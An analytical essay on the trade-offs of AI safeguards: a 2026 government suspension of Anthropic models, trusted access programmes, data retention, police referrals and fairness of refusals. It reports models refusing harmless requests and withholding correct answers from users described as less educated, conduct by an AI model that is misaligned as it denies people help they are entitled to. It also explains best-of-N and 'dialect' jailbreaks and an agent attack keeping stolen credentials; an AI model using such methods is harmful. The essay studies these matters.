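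On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 launched, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) criticizes the government's letter for giving no specific details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented.

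Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, thinks the order's real aim was a general shutdown. In *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), he compares it with US policy in the early 1990s, when the government treated encryption software as a munition and tightly restricted its export. The Clinton administration loosened many of those controls later in the decade. Swire has no direct evidence of the government's motive, but the order did stop Americans from using the models, and the government didn't have to justify a domestic ban.

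A future order might not disrupt Americans' access if companies could tell which users were American. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to clients, tells companies to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. Such checks would reduce the disruption but require more personal data.

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised a letter of protest to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the national cyber director. More than 40 people had signed it by Sunday evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and nearly 150 had by Tuesday. The signatories argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers. The head of one security company told SC Media that policy binds defenders but not their adversaries.

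SecurityWeek reports that the letter also called Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". If so, the order did little to stop attackers, and defenders lost little beyond the time it took to switch. The signatories also worried about longer-term effects. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Stamos said that the government had set a precedent against American models doing defensive security research. Companies have less reason to build their best security tools if they expect those tools to provoke a ban.

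On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Constantin (2026) reported in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* that Fable 5 remained restricted. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign organisations that had been using Mythos 5 waited longer because Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government.

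The government kept some of the control it had gained. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on procedures for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to important new models, along with staff and computing power for testing them.

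Some of this may make the models safer, because government testers can find problems that a company has missed or would rather ignore. But it also lets one administration influence when a private company sells its product and to whom. In the same month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Some European lawmakers described the American power to cut off access as a "kill switch" and said the EU needed its own AI.

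Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block an unsafe model, but it wants Congress to set up a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical evidence. The government could still have acted against Fable 5 under such a process, but it would have had to explain what was wrong. Anthropic says officials had given only verbal evidence by the time the models went offline in June.

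### What defenders stood to lose

Mozilla's work on Firefox shows how useful these models can be to defenders. Its team first searched the browser's code with Claude Opus 4.6, which led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs. It then fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, had identified, according to Mozilla's account in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026).

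That is about twelve times as many, though the comparison wasn't controlled and Mozilla may have searched more widely the second time. Mozilla says an elite human researcher could have found any of the bugs, but The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* points out that no human team could have found so many so quickly. Defenders who lose such a model therefore mainly lose time, and every flaw they haven't yet found stays open to attackers.

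Defenders probably lost much less from the June order than one would expect from the figure of 271. The order covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but not Anthropic's other models, so approved organisations may have been able to go back to Mythos Preview. Fable 5's safeguards already blocked most searches for vulnerabilities. The Firefox result is a better guide to what defenders would lose from a long ban on every model of this kind.

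Mozilla was also one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos Preview. The makers of a less famous program with just as many flaws would have had to wait for it.

### Who gets into a trusted access programme

*Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that Anthropic's first programme, Project Glasswing, began in April 2026 with about 50 partners and that the company announced about 150 more, in over 15 countries, in June. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, after the government's order, only a set of US organisations could use it, and Anthropic was coordinating with the government before admitting others, according to the technology site tbreak. The Nigerian laboratory working on a Lassa vaccine could not have got the model at that point, however strong its case.

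Anthropic has since opened the Cyber Verification Program for security teams and the Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists. Kira (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.1*, explains that the cyber programme at first loosened safeguards only on the smaller Opus and Sonnet models, with Mythos to follow. By November, successful applicants could also get Mythos 5.1 and 5.2.

Applicants must work in a field that the normal safeguards obstruct, and Anthropic decides whether to accept them. Its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, directs people to the two programmes but does not give the standard applicants must meet or a way to appeal.

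OpenAI also runs such a programme, called Trusted Access for Cyber. George Liu, who enrolled in it and later applied to Anthropic's, calls the two similar in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*. Both companies are private and choose their customers, so a rejected applicant generally has no right to a reason or a hearing. The applicant can try the other company, but that helps little if both distrust the same kinds of people, such as independent researchers with no employer to vouch for them.

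Kembery and Reed (2024) criticised this kind of discretion in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, before either programme existed. They noted that OpenAI's safety framework mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for who counted as trusted. They warned that a company could err by admitting risky customers because they pay well, or by restricting access so tightly that an unrepresentative few make the decisions about advanced AI.

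They suggest that each developer publish a table with groups of users down the side, such as governments, auditors, researchers and the public, and kinds of access along the top, from a chat window to the downloadable weights. Each cell would record whether the evidence supports giving that group that access. The developer would also commit in advance to the conditions for granting and withdrawing access. Anthropic's two programmes separate users by profession, but applicants could plan better if they knew what could make them lose access. A fair procedure would also need an appeal to someone other than the person who made the first decision.

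Chinese developers face the same choices. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Z.ai was giving only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. By October, GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model for hacking, and Epoch AI was using it to attack Firefox.

### How far open-weight models trail

If anyone can download a model almost as good as a restricted one, the restricted model's owner gains less power from the restriction. Researchers measure how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models by counting the time since a closed model first reached the open-weight model's current score.

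Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, assessed how far open-weight models lagged in general ability on 3 December, and Epoch AI estimated the average lag for the first months of 2026. AISI tested hacking ability, which Barry later analysed in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Time behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | 93 days |
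| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo (American) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (Chinese) | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 (Chinese) | 6 to 7 months |

The gap seems to be larger for hacking than for general ability, though the tests differ. It isn't clear whether the gap is closing. AISI found a smaller gap than the 6 to 10 months it had measured for most of 2025, but Barry's figure for a newer model is at the upper end of AISI's range.

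The gap of only a few months between closed and open models helps most with dependence. A company that loses access to Fable 5 can fall back on an open model about as good as the best model of last summer or autumn, if it has the computers and staff to run one. Nobody can take the downloaded copy away, but the company still depends on someone else for the next version. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open weights from open source, which also includes the training data and code needed to replicate the model. None of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with the full recipe for its data.

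Open-weight models also compete with closed ones for market share. In September the top four models on one general index were closed and the next four were open. The best open model scored three points below the leader and cost 60 per cent as much. Lambert's newsletter Interconnects describes Moonshot AI, the Chinese maker of Kimi K3, as competing directly with Anthropic and OpenAI with far fewer resources. Safety measures haven't stopped this competition, though it might have been stronger without them.

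Open-weight models do less to limit political control. The best ones are Chinese, and an American agency that won't use them is about six months behind the frontier rather than three. Most other countries have to choose between models from companies that answer to the American or Chinese government. They can keep any open-weight models they have downloaded, whereas Fable 5's foreign customers could not keep their access to it in June.

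The gap in ability can grow even if the gap in months stays constant. Epoch AI's four-month gap corresponded to eight points on its capability index. If closed models began to improve twice as fast and open ones stayed four months behind, the gap would be about sixteen points. These comparisons also use only released models, so they leave out any lead that a developer's staff have from models still in testing. Howard's worry about insiders using AI to build better AI is mostly about that lead.

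Getting a model a few months late matters in a contest, where the advantage comes from having a better model than the opponent. Any particular ability becomes widely available after a while, but by then the people with privileged access have a newer model, so everyone else is always some months behind. The delay hardly matters for many other purposes, such as translation, which can be done well with last summer's model.

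The same gap limits how long a restriction can protect anyone. Mythos 5.2 came out in November 2026, so if open-weight models stay six to seven months behind on hacking, one should match it in May or June 2027. AISI describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare, but warns that its measurements don't predict how soon open models will repeat the latest jumps. In half a year, a browser maker can find and repair many flaws, but a hospital that updates its equipment once a year may not have installed the repairs.

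Once an open-weight model matches an ability that a closed model blocks, the block would stop only attackers who lack the skill or the computers to run the open-weight model. A developer could therefore commit in advance to review each restriction when that happens. This commitment would fit naturally in Kembery and Reed's published conditions for granting access.

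## Privacy of users

A developer has to look at what people do with its model to notice misuse, and it has to find out who they are to limit access to certain people. Some safety measures therefore involve storing conversations, some require proof of age or identity, and a few result in the police reading what a user typed. Users can be worse off even if nobody mishandles the information. For example, a patient who doubts that a conversation is confidential may leave out an important symptom.

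### Misuse spread over many requests

A classifier that judges each request separately can stop an openly dangerous one, but it can miss an attack made of ordinary-looking requests. Suppose someone asks a model to list a company's internet-facing computers, explain a flaw in one of its programs, write a script that tries passwords and compress a large folder. A system administrator might ask for any of these. Only the sequence looks suspicious, and a developer that deletes each request after the model answers cannot examine the sequence.

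Other attackers rely on repetition. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a request, hoping that one will work. If each variation has an independent 1 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one of 300 works is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent.

A developer could catch some of this without storing any text by counting how often a classifier flags each account. An account with 300 near misses would stand out. But the count would miss the four-step break-in if none of the steps triggered a flag. It also wouldn't let investigators search past conversations for a method of attack they had only just learned about.

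Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes a real attack on roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Some attackers also steal the logins of a developer's customers, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. A thief's requests may look normal until someone compares them with the account's usual activity, so monitoring that makes this comparison protects the customer as well as the public.

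Users give up some privacy when a company stores their conversations, but they may get fewer wrongful blocks in return. Anthropic said when it launched Fable 5 that the data would help it identify and reduce false positives. A company that keeps no conversations has a hard time working out why its classifier blocked, for example, a vaccine researcher.

### Thirty days of storage

Many businesses had contracts for zero data retention, under which Anthropic didn't keep their prompts and answers once the model had replied. Banks, hospitals and law firms wanted this because they handle confidential information. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic ended the arrangement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and began storing all prompts to those models, and their answers, for 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models under the rule by November, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

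Customers could keep zero data retention on older models, so a law firm that couldn't let its data be stored had to give up the better model to keep its privacy. People on Claude's consumer plans saw no change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

The amount of text at risk grows with the storage period. If requests are kept for 30 days instead of not being stored, a firm that sends 10,000 a day will have 300,000 in storage at any time. A thief who broke in, or a court that ordered disclosure, could get a month of the firm's requests.

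Under the current policy, no Anthropic employee can read these conversations by default. Automated systems examine them, and a small group of approved reviewers can open any that the systems flag as potentially harmful. A log that reviewers can't alter records every access. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

Anthropic's *API and data retention* makes a large exception for flagged text. The company may keep a flagged chat or session for up to two years, even for customers with zero data retention. If the systems wrongly flagged five of the firm's 10,000 requests each day, about 3,650 innocent conversations could be stored after two years. These would probably include some of the firm's most sensitive conversations, since a classifier is more likely to flag a question about poisoning than one about a spreadsheet.

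Anthropic's promise about who may read the text has also become weaker. The June version of its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* permitted staff access only if a conversation was flagged for "potential serious harm" or the customer asked in writing. The current version drops "serious" and mentions a flag only as an example of what can lead to human review. It also leaves out an earlier assurance that reviewers' tools prevent copying and downloading. The reviewers may be working exactly as before, but customers now have fewer specific commitments to hold the company to.

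OpenAI has similar rules for businesses and software developers who connect to its models directly. By default it keeps logs for up to 30 days. These may include prompts, answers and classifier results. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or if reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. Customers need OpenAI's approval for zero data retention. OpenAI can notify a customer in writing and then withdraw zero data retention for particular models while it investigates a severe risk. OpenAI's staff may then read what the classifiers flag.

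### Keeping the records with the customer

OpenAI previewed an alternative in August 2026, and Anthropic announced its own, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. Anthropic had consulted more than 100 customers, including the largest US banks. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that Anthropic gets most of its revenue from businesses, so these customers had unusual leverage.

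Under Anthropic's design, the model answers and the ordinary classifiers still screen each exchange. The prompts and answers then go into cloud storage that the customer controls, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons or the use of stolen credentials. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the length of the window.

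When the systems find a worrying pattern, they create an alert called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or answers. According to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026), the customer's security team looks up the conversations, decides what happened and reports back to Anthropic, whose staff don't read the conversations.

OpenAI's version is called Private Safety Processing. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company receives only a limited signal about the type and severity of a suspected problem, which it can use to decide whether to act against the customer. A customer who wants to appeal can choose to send OpenAI the relevant conversations, so a firm that did nothing wrong may have to give up some confidentiality to prove it.

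| Arrangement | Where the stored conversations are | Who may read a flagged one |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard rule for its most capable models, bought directly | With Anthropic | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI's zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | In the customer's storage | The customer's staff |
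| OpenAI's Private Retention | With OpenAI, encrypted | Nobody at OpenAI, unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | With OpenAI | OpenAI staff |

Both companies' designs protect the customer's secrets better than those of the customer's employees. If an employee asks Claude about an illness on a work account and the system wrongly flags the conversation, a colleague may read it, though many employees would prefer that a stranger at Anthropic did.

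The protection also excludes some data. Files that a customer uploads through Anthropic's file service remain there until someone deletes them or they expire, and Anthropic can keep data from its code-running tool for up to 30 days. The service doesn't necessarily block these features, so a programmer can use them without noticing that the protection doesn't apply. It does block some others, such as new batch jobs. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies once the data has reached the customer's storage, which seems to conflict with the two-year exception for flagged chats.

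US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps images suspected of containing such material for manual review under every arrangement.

Leaving the review to customers may weaken detection. If a company's own managers were planning an attack, the alert would go to that company. Linking activity across companies is probably also harder when each company's records are stored separately under separate keys. Anthropic limits the first problem by offering the system only to eligible organisations.

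Anthropic charges nothing for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage. They also need people to investigate the alerts, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. A large bank already has such a team, but a small medical practice probably doesn't.

The system entered public beta on 23 November 2026. Eligible customers can use it directly or through Amazon and Google, and support for Microsoft's platform is planned. In the meantime, Anthropic let some customers use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal work, an exemption it can withdraw. Neither the system nor the exemption is available to individual subscribers. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that OpenAI's consumer plans never had zero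 data retention either.

### Proof of age and identity

Identity checks require users to give up some privacy before they type anything. Trusted access programmes need these checks to establish who an applicant is. Under the American order of June 2026, Anthropic would have had to learn every user's nationality to keep serving Americans.

OpenAI began rolling out an age check in ChatGPT in January 2026. The system estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as how long the account has existed and when during the day it is used. An adult mistaken for a minor can regain full access by sending a selfie or government ID to Persona, an outside company that verifies identities.

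The estimate now affects more of what people can ask. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports that users whom OpenAI believes to be under 18 will get less practical information about weapons, even if they show no sign of violent intent. OpenAI has not undertaken to publish the system's error rates. If it misjudged 1 per cent of 500 million adults, five million people would have to choose between handing over a selfie or document and using a restricted product. (Both numbers are hypothetical.)

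A selfie can't reliably show whether someone is 17 or 19, so some adults are mistaken for minors in age checks. They then need an identity document to prove their age, and some don't have one.

Identity documents can also leak, and people cannot change their face or date of birth as they could a stolen password. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that an attack on a customer service contractor might have exposed photos of identity documents from about 70,000 users. People had sent in the photos to appeal against decisions about their age, so mistakes in the age check had helped create the store of documents that the attacker reached. Deleting each document straight after the check would reduce this risk, though not while an appeal is open.

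### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, before dying by suicide. Six of the victims were at a secondary school.

OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its monitoring flagged conversations about gun violence. Employees discussed whether to tell the police, but the company did not. After the shooting, it said the conversations had not met its threshold for reporting at the time, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. It also found that the attacker had later opened a second account.

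Families of victims have sued OpenAI. They allege in court filings that the company knew enough to foresee an attack and should have warned the authorities.

Nobody can say whether a warning from OpenAI would have prevented the shooting. The police had already visited the attacker's home over mental health concerns, and had once removed guns that they later returned to their owner. A report might have led them to act differently, or it might only have added to the several warnings they already had.

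By April 2026 OpenAI was describing its criteria as flexible. It still looked for an imminent and credible risk, but a user no longer had to spell out a target, a means and a time. Trained staff review the automated flags in context, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. From July to September the company made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement. It says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo points out that it gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders can't tell whether the number rose after the shooting.

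### Where to set the threshold

Supporters of a lower threshold can argue that failing to report a dangerous user is a much worse mistake than reporting a harmless one. An unnecessary visit from the police is unpleasant, but most people recover from it, whereas deaths in a shooting can't be undone. The police may also know things that an AI company doesn't, such as whether the user owns a gun or has threatened anyone before. Combined with those facts, a worrying conversation that falls short of proof could be enough for the police to act. And banning a user without reporting them leaves them free to carry on elsewhere, as the second account in the Tumbler Ridge case suggests.

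One argument against a lower reporting threshold is that most of the extra reports would probably concern people who were never going to hurt anyone, because threats of violence are common in fiction, jokes and angry venting, while real plots are rare. Suppose the current threshold produces 200 referrals, of which 40 involve a real plot, and a lower one produces 2,000, of which 60 do. The extra 1,800 referrals would include 20 more real plots, with 89 mistaken reports for each. That might well be acceptable if the people reported by mistake faced only a short conversation at the door, but not if they spent weeks in a cell.

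An arrest in Brazil shows how serious the consequences can be. OpenAI passed information about a 36-year-old farmer to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities accused him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching the boy. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only what he had typed, not ChatGPT's replies.

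If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child's life. The lawyer's complaint matters either way, because the same message can read very differently depending on whether the model was helping to write a story or trying to talk someone out of a plan. Sending the whole conversation would make mistakes less likely but would also give the police more of what the user said in private.

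A low threshold could also frighten off people who need help. Unwanted violent thoughts are a well-known symptom of obsessive-compulsive disorder, and many people who have them are horrified by them and never act on them. Someone who expects a visit from the police may stop describing such thoughts to a chatbot, and perhaps to anyone. Dangerous users can switch to an open-weight model on their own computer, where no company reads their conversations. If enough people in both groups leave, companies could discover fewer plots with a lower threshold than with a higher one.

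This last possibility is speculative, and so is my guess of 20 extra plots.

OpenAI's October announcement did not include the accuracy of its referrals or an estimate of how many people have stopped confiding in ChatGPT, and the right threshold for making a referral depends on both.

### Counting the loss of privacy

An outsider would need at least three numbers from each company: how many conversations its staff read, how many people it referred to the police, and how many of those referrals proved mistaken. The outsider would also need a total to compare each number with. Two hundred referrals would be a far higher rate if reviewers had read 300 conversations than if they had read 300,000.

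Anthropic could easily publish how often reviewers open stored conversations, since it already logs each time they do. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers read the conversations themselves, so they would have to supply the count.

The number of mistaken referrals is harder to establish. If the police visit someone and find nothing, there may have been no threat, or the visit may have ended it. For each country, a useful report would count separately the referrals that led to no action, an offer of help, an arrest, a charge or a conviction. It would also count the people the company flagged but chose not to report, and who it later learned had attacked someone, because otherwise a company could look more accurate by reporting almost nobody.

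OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. The reports will include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans.

Regulators are having trouble getting information too. British Columbia's privacy commissioner, who is investigating, ordered OpenAI to produce documents related to the Tumbler Ridge shooting. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

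## Fairness among users

Safety measures can burden some users far more than others. Suppose people send a chatbot a million harmless requests, 950,000 in standard English and 50,000 in a dialect. If the chatbot's safety classifier wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the first group and 4 per cent of the second, it blocks 950 requests in standard English and 2,000 in the dialect. The overall false positive rate is only 0.3 per cent, but dialect speakers send 5 per cent of the requests and get 68 per cent of the wrongful blocks.

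One way to measure this unfairness is to compare the share of each group's harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. Here the gap is 3.9 percentage points. The comparison works only if the requests are equally harmless. If nurses ask about overdoses more often than accountants do, a classifier may block nurses more often even if it treats the same question identically from both. The cleanest tests therefore repeat a request and change only the dialect, the language or a detail about the user.

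The groups can also be the people a text is about. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) compares the false positive rate for comments that mention an identity, such as "transgender" or "Jewish", with the rate for comments that don't. It does the same for false negatives, abusive comments that the classifier misses. Under the equality of odds standard, a classifier is fair if each error rate is the same for both sets of comments.

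### Dialects and identity terms

A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, so it also learns the labellers' mistakes. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that features of African American English were correlated with higher toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets. Models trained on this data were up to twice as likely to label a tweet as offensive if it was in African American English or came from a user who identified as African American. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) also found racial bias in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets.

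A similar problem can arise even when the labels are accurate. Suppose 5 per cent of all training comments are abusive, but 60 per cent of those containing the word "gay" are abusive, because the comments come from places where people use it as an insult. The classifier can reduce its errors on this data by treating the word as a sign of abuse. It will then tend to flag a gay person's post about a wedding if the post contains the word. *SS-BERT* (2021) describes this imbalance as a cause of false positives.

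*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reported that 4.1 per cent of the model-written passages that Google's toxicity classifier scored as probably toxic contained the word "gay", compared with 0.7 per cent of all passages. A researcher read 50 flagged passages and judged 32 per cent harmless, 34 per cent toxic and the rest unclear.

Some newer models do much better. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four current language models as hate speech classifiers, using sentence templates in which only the group changed. The differences in false positives between seven groups largely disappeared. The remaining differences in the full test came from reclaimed slurs, which group members use about themselves and which the test included for only some groups. These models mostly avoid flagging harmless mentions of a group, but they may still flag people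 who use reclaimed slurs.

Smaller and older models still flag or refuse harmless text about minority identities. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), two of them flagged a sentence about how hard and freeing it was to come out to one's parents. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3 per cent of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5 per cent of those that mentioned Latinos. A related model refused to respond to "Judaism is my heritage and my identity", on the grounds that its response might seem discriminatory.

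### Languages with little training data

Developers have far more safety examples in English than in Swahili or Igbo, so models have less data for learning to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in those languages. That can lead models to refuse more harmless requests, miss more harmful ones, or both.

In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) put 768 requests to 24 models in eight languages. Most of the requests asked for help in gaining power or taking it away from someone else. When the user would gain power at nobody's expense, the odds of refusal in Swahili were 1.68 times the average for the eight languages, and the odds in German were 0.63 times the average. If the average refusal rate were 3 per cent, those odds would mean refusal rates of about 5 per cent in Swahili and 2 per cent in German. Two of the models wrote such poor Swahili that the researchers left them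 out of the comparison.

Refusal rates averaged across models differed by at most five percentage points between languages for any type of request, because different models refused more often in different languages. Within a single model, the odds ratio between the most and least refused languages was 1.5 to 2 times what chance would produce. The average across models therefore understates the unfairness to someone who relies on one model.

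Refusal rates also measure only part of the help that users lose. *TukaBench* (2026) found that models often refused close to half of its harmless prompts across English and six African languages. The languages differed more clearly in answer quality, with more incoherent or off-topic answers to prompts in the African languages. Two groups can therefore have harmless prompts refused at the same rate while one gets much less useful help.

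Safety measures that cover a language poorly also let more harmful requests through. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that models often answer harmful requests as well as harmless ones in languages with little training data. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), one safety classifier flagged fewer than 10 per cent of requests for misinformation in Igbo, but often more than 30 to 50 per cent in other languages. That classifier may wrongly block fewer requests from Igbo speakers, but it also gives them less protection from false stories in their language.

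### What users say about themselves

A model may treat the same request differently when it knows something about the person asking. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) gave AI agents 176 harmless tasks under three conditions: no information about the user, a short description of an ordinary job and hobbies, or that description plus the sentence "I have a mental health condition." Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8 per cent of the tasks with no description, 38.1 per cent with the ordinary one and 46.0 per cent with the added sentence.

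The job and hobbies accounted for more than half of the increase in refusals. The mental health sentence added about 14 refusals, and its effect was not always statistically reliable across the models tested. The harmless tasks were also counterparts of malicious ones, so everyday tasks would probably be refused less often. Still, a chatbot that remembers what users tell it could include such a sentence with every later request.

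A wrongful refusal can also hurt some people more than others. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), people who had sought mental health support from chatbots described refusals as invalidating, and some felt the system was watching them. An accountant may just rephrase the question, while someone in distress may stop asking for help.

A user's education and nationality can also affect whether a model answers. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) asked three models 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, adding short descriptions of the user. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11 per cent of the time when the user was described as a less educated, non-native English speaker, and 3.6 per cent of the time with no description. GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B showed no such increase. Claude withheld answers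 that it gave to other users, in some cases because the question seemed too technical for someone from a small village. That looks more like condescension than caution about misuse, though training a model not to misinform people could encourage both.

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two small models to complete 2,219 sentences drawn from Wikipedia. One model, Gemma 3 12B, was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who said "I'm Black Male" than one who said "I'm White Male". Haq and Saldías attribute the difference to safety filters, but only 38 of the 1,743 refusals cited a policy or said outright that the model couldn't help. Almost all the others were evasions, such as requests for the full prompt. Users who received evasions still didn't get what they asked for, but loosening a safety filter might not help them.

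They also report that writing in dialect almost eliminated refusals, an effect they call a "dialect jailbreak". But the prompts in dialect left out the user's description, and so did a control prompt in standard English. The control drew 95 evasions, compared with 116 for African American English and 16 for Singapore English. So for African American English, the improvement seems to come from leaving out the description rather than from the dialect.

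There is some evidence that these effects are shrinking. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 open models by telling them to adopt personas, such as a Black person or a Muslim, and rate how offensive a text was. Llama 2 13B wrongly refused 87 per cent of the time, and Llama 3.2 3B only 0.1 per cent. But the rate for Google's Gemma models rose from 0.2 per cent in an early version to 13 per cent in a later one of similar size. The models were playing these roles, not responding to users who described themselves this way, so the results may not apply to such users.

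### "The Alignment Veto"

Safety training can also make models reluctant to describe what people in some countries think. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on 864 survey questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, and compared the answers with 1.53 million survey responses. Forty-seven of the questions were neutral, such as how important family is, and 29 concerned subjects that safety training often targets, including homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance. The rest fell in between.

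Models trained to follow instructions refused 23.9 per cent of the sensitive questions and 12.4 per cent of the neutral ones. The researchers scored each answer by how close it came to the national average:

score = 1 − |model's answer − survey average| ÷ length of the scale

If the survey average is 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 4 and the model answers 2, the score is 1 − 1.2 ÷ 3 = 0.6.

The model OLMo 3 32B refused 9 per cent of the sensitive questions after the first of three successive training stages, 19 per cent after the second and 36 per cent after the third. The answers it did give became no less accurate, scoring 0.60, 0.67 and 0.67.

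Zahraei and colleagues also estimated what models might have answered if they had not refused. Just before writing its first token, a model assigns a probability to every possible token. The researchers took the probabilities for the permitted answers, rescaled them to add up to one and calculated the average answer. Across the models, these hidden answers scored 0.718, compared with 0.690 for the answers the models gave freely. The researchers call this an "alignment veto", because the model seems to have a reasonable answer that its training stops it from giving. When they weakened the activations associated with refusal, the model gave that answer.

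The evidence that training suppresses answers is stronger than the evidence that the suppressed answers are better. The difference of 0.028 is less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale, and it disappeared when the researchers used a broader set of 222 sensitive questions. Suppression also doesn't explain every failure, because models readily gave wrong answers to nine of the 29 questions, many of them about gender equality.

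The burden on users differs by country, but a high refusal rate can accompany accurate answers. Models refused questions about Palestine most often, 35 per cent of the time, yet their answers about it were the most accurate. Answers about Algeria scored 19.8 points lower on a 100-point scale. The scores cover only the questions that models answered, so the gap doesn't measure how refusals affect Algerians.

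Asking the model how an average person from the country would answer, instead of telling it to be that person, reduced refusals and improved accuracy. A student who knows to do this is at less of a disadvantage than one who doesn't. GPT-5 gave the most accurate answers with almost no extra refusals on sensitive questions, so a developer can apparently avoid most of this problem.

### Access for people without an institution

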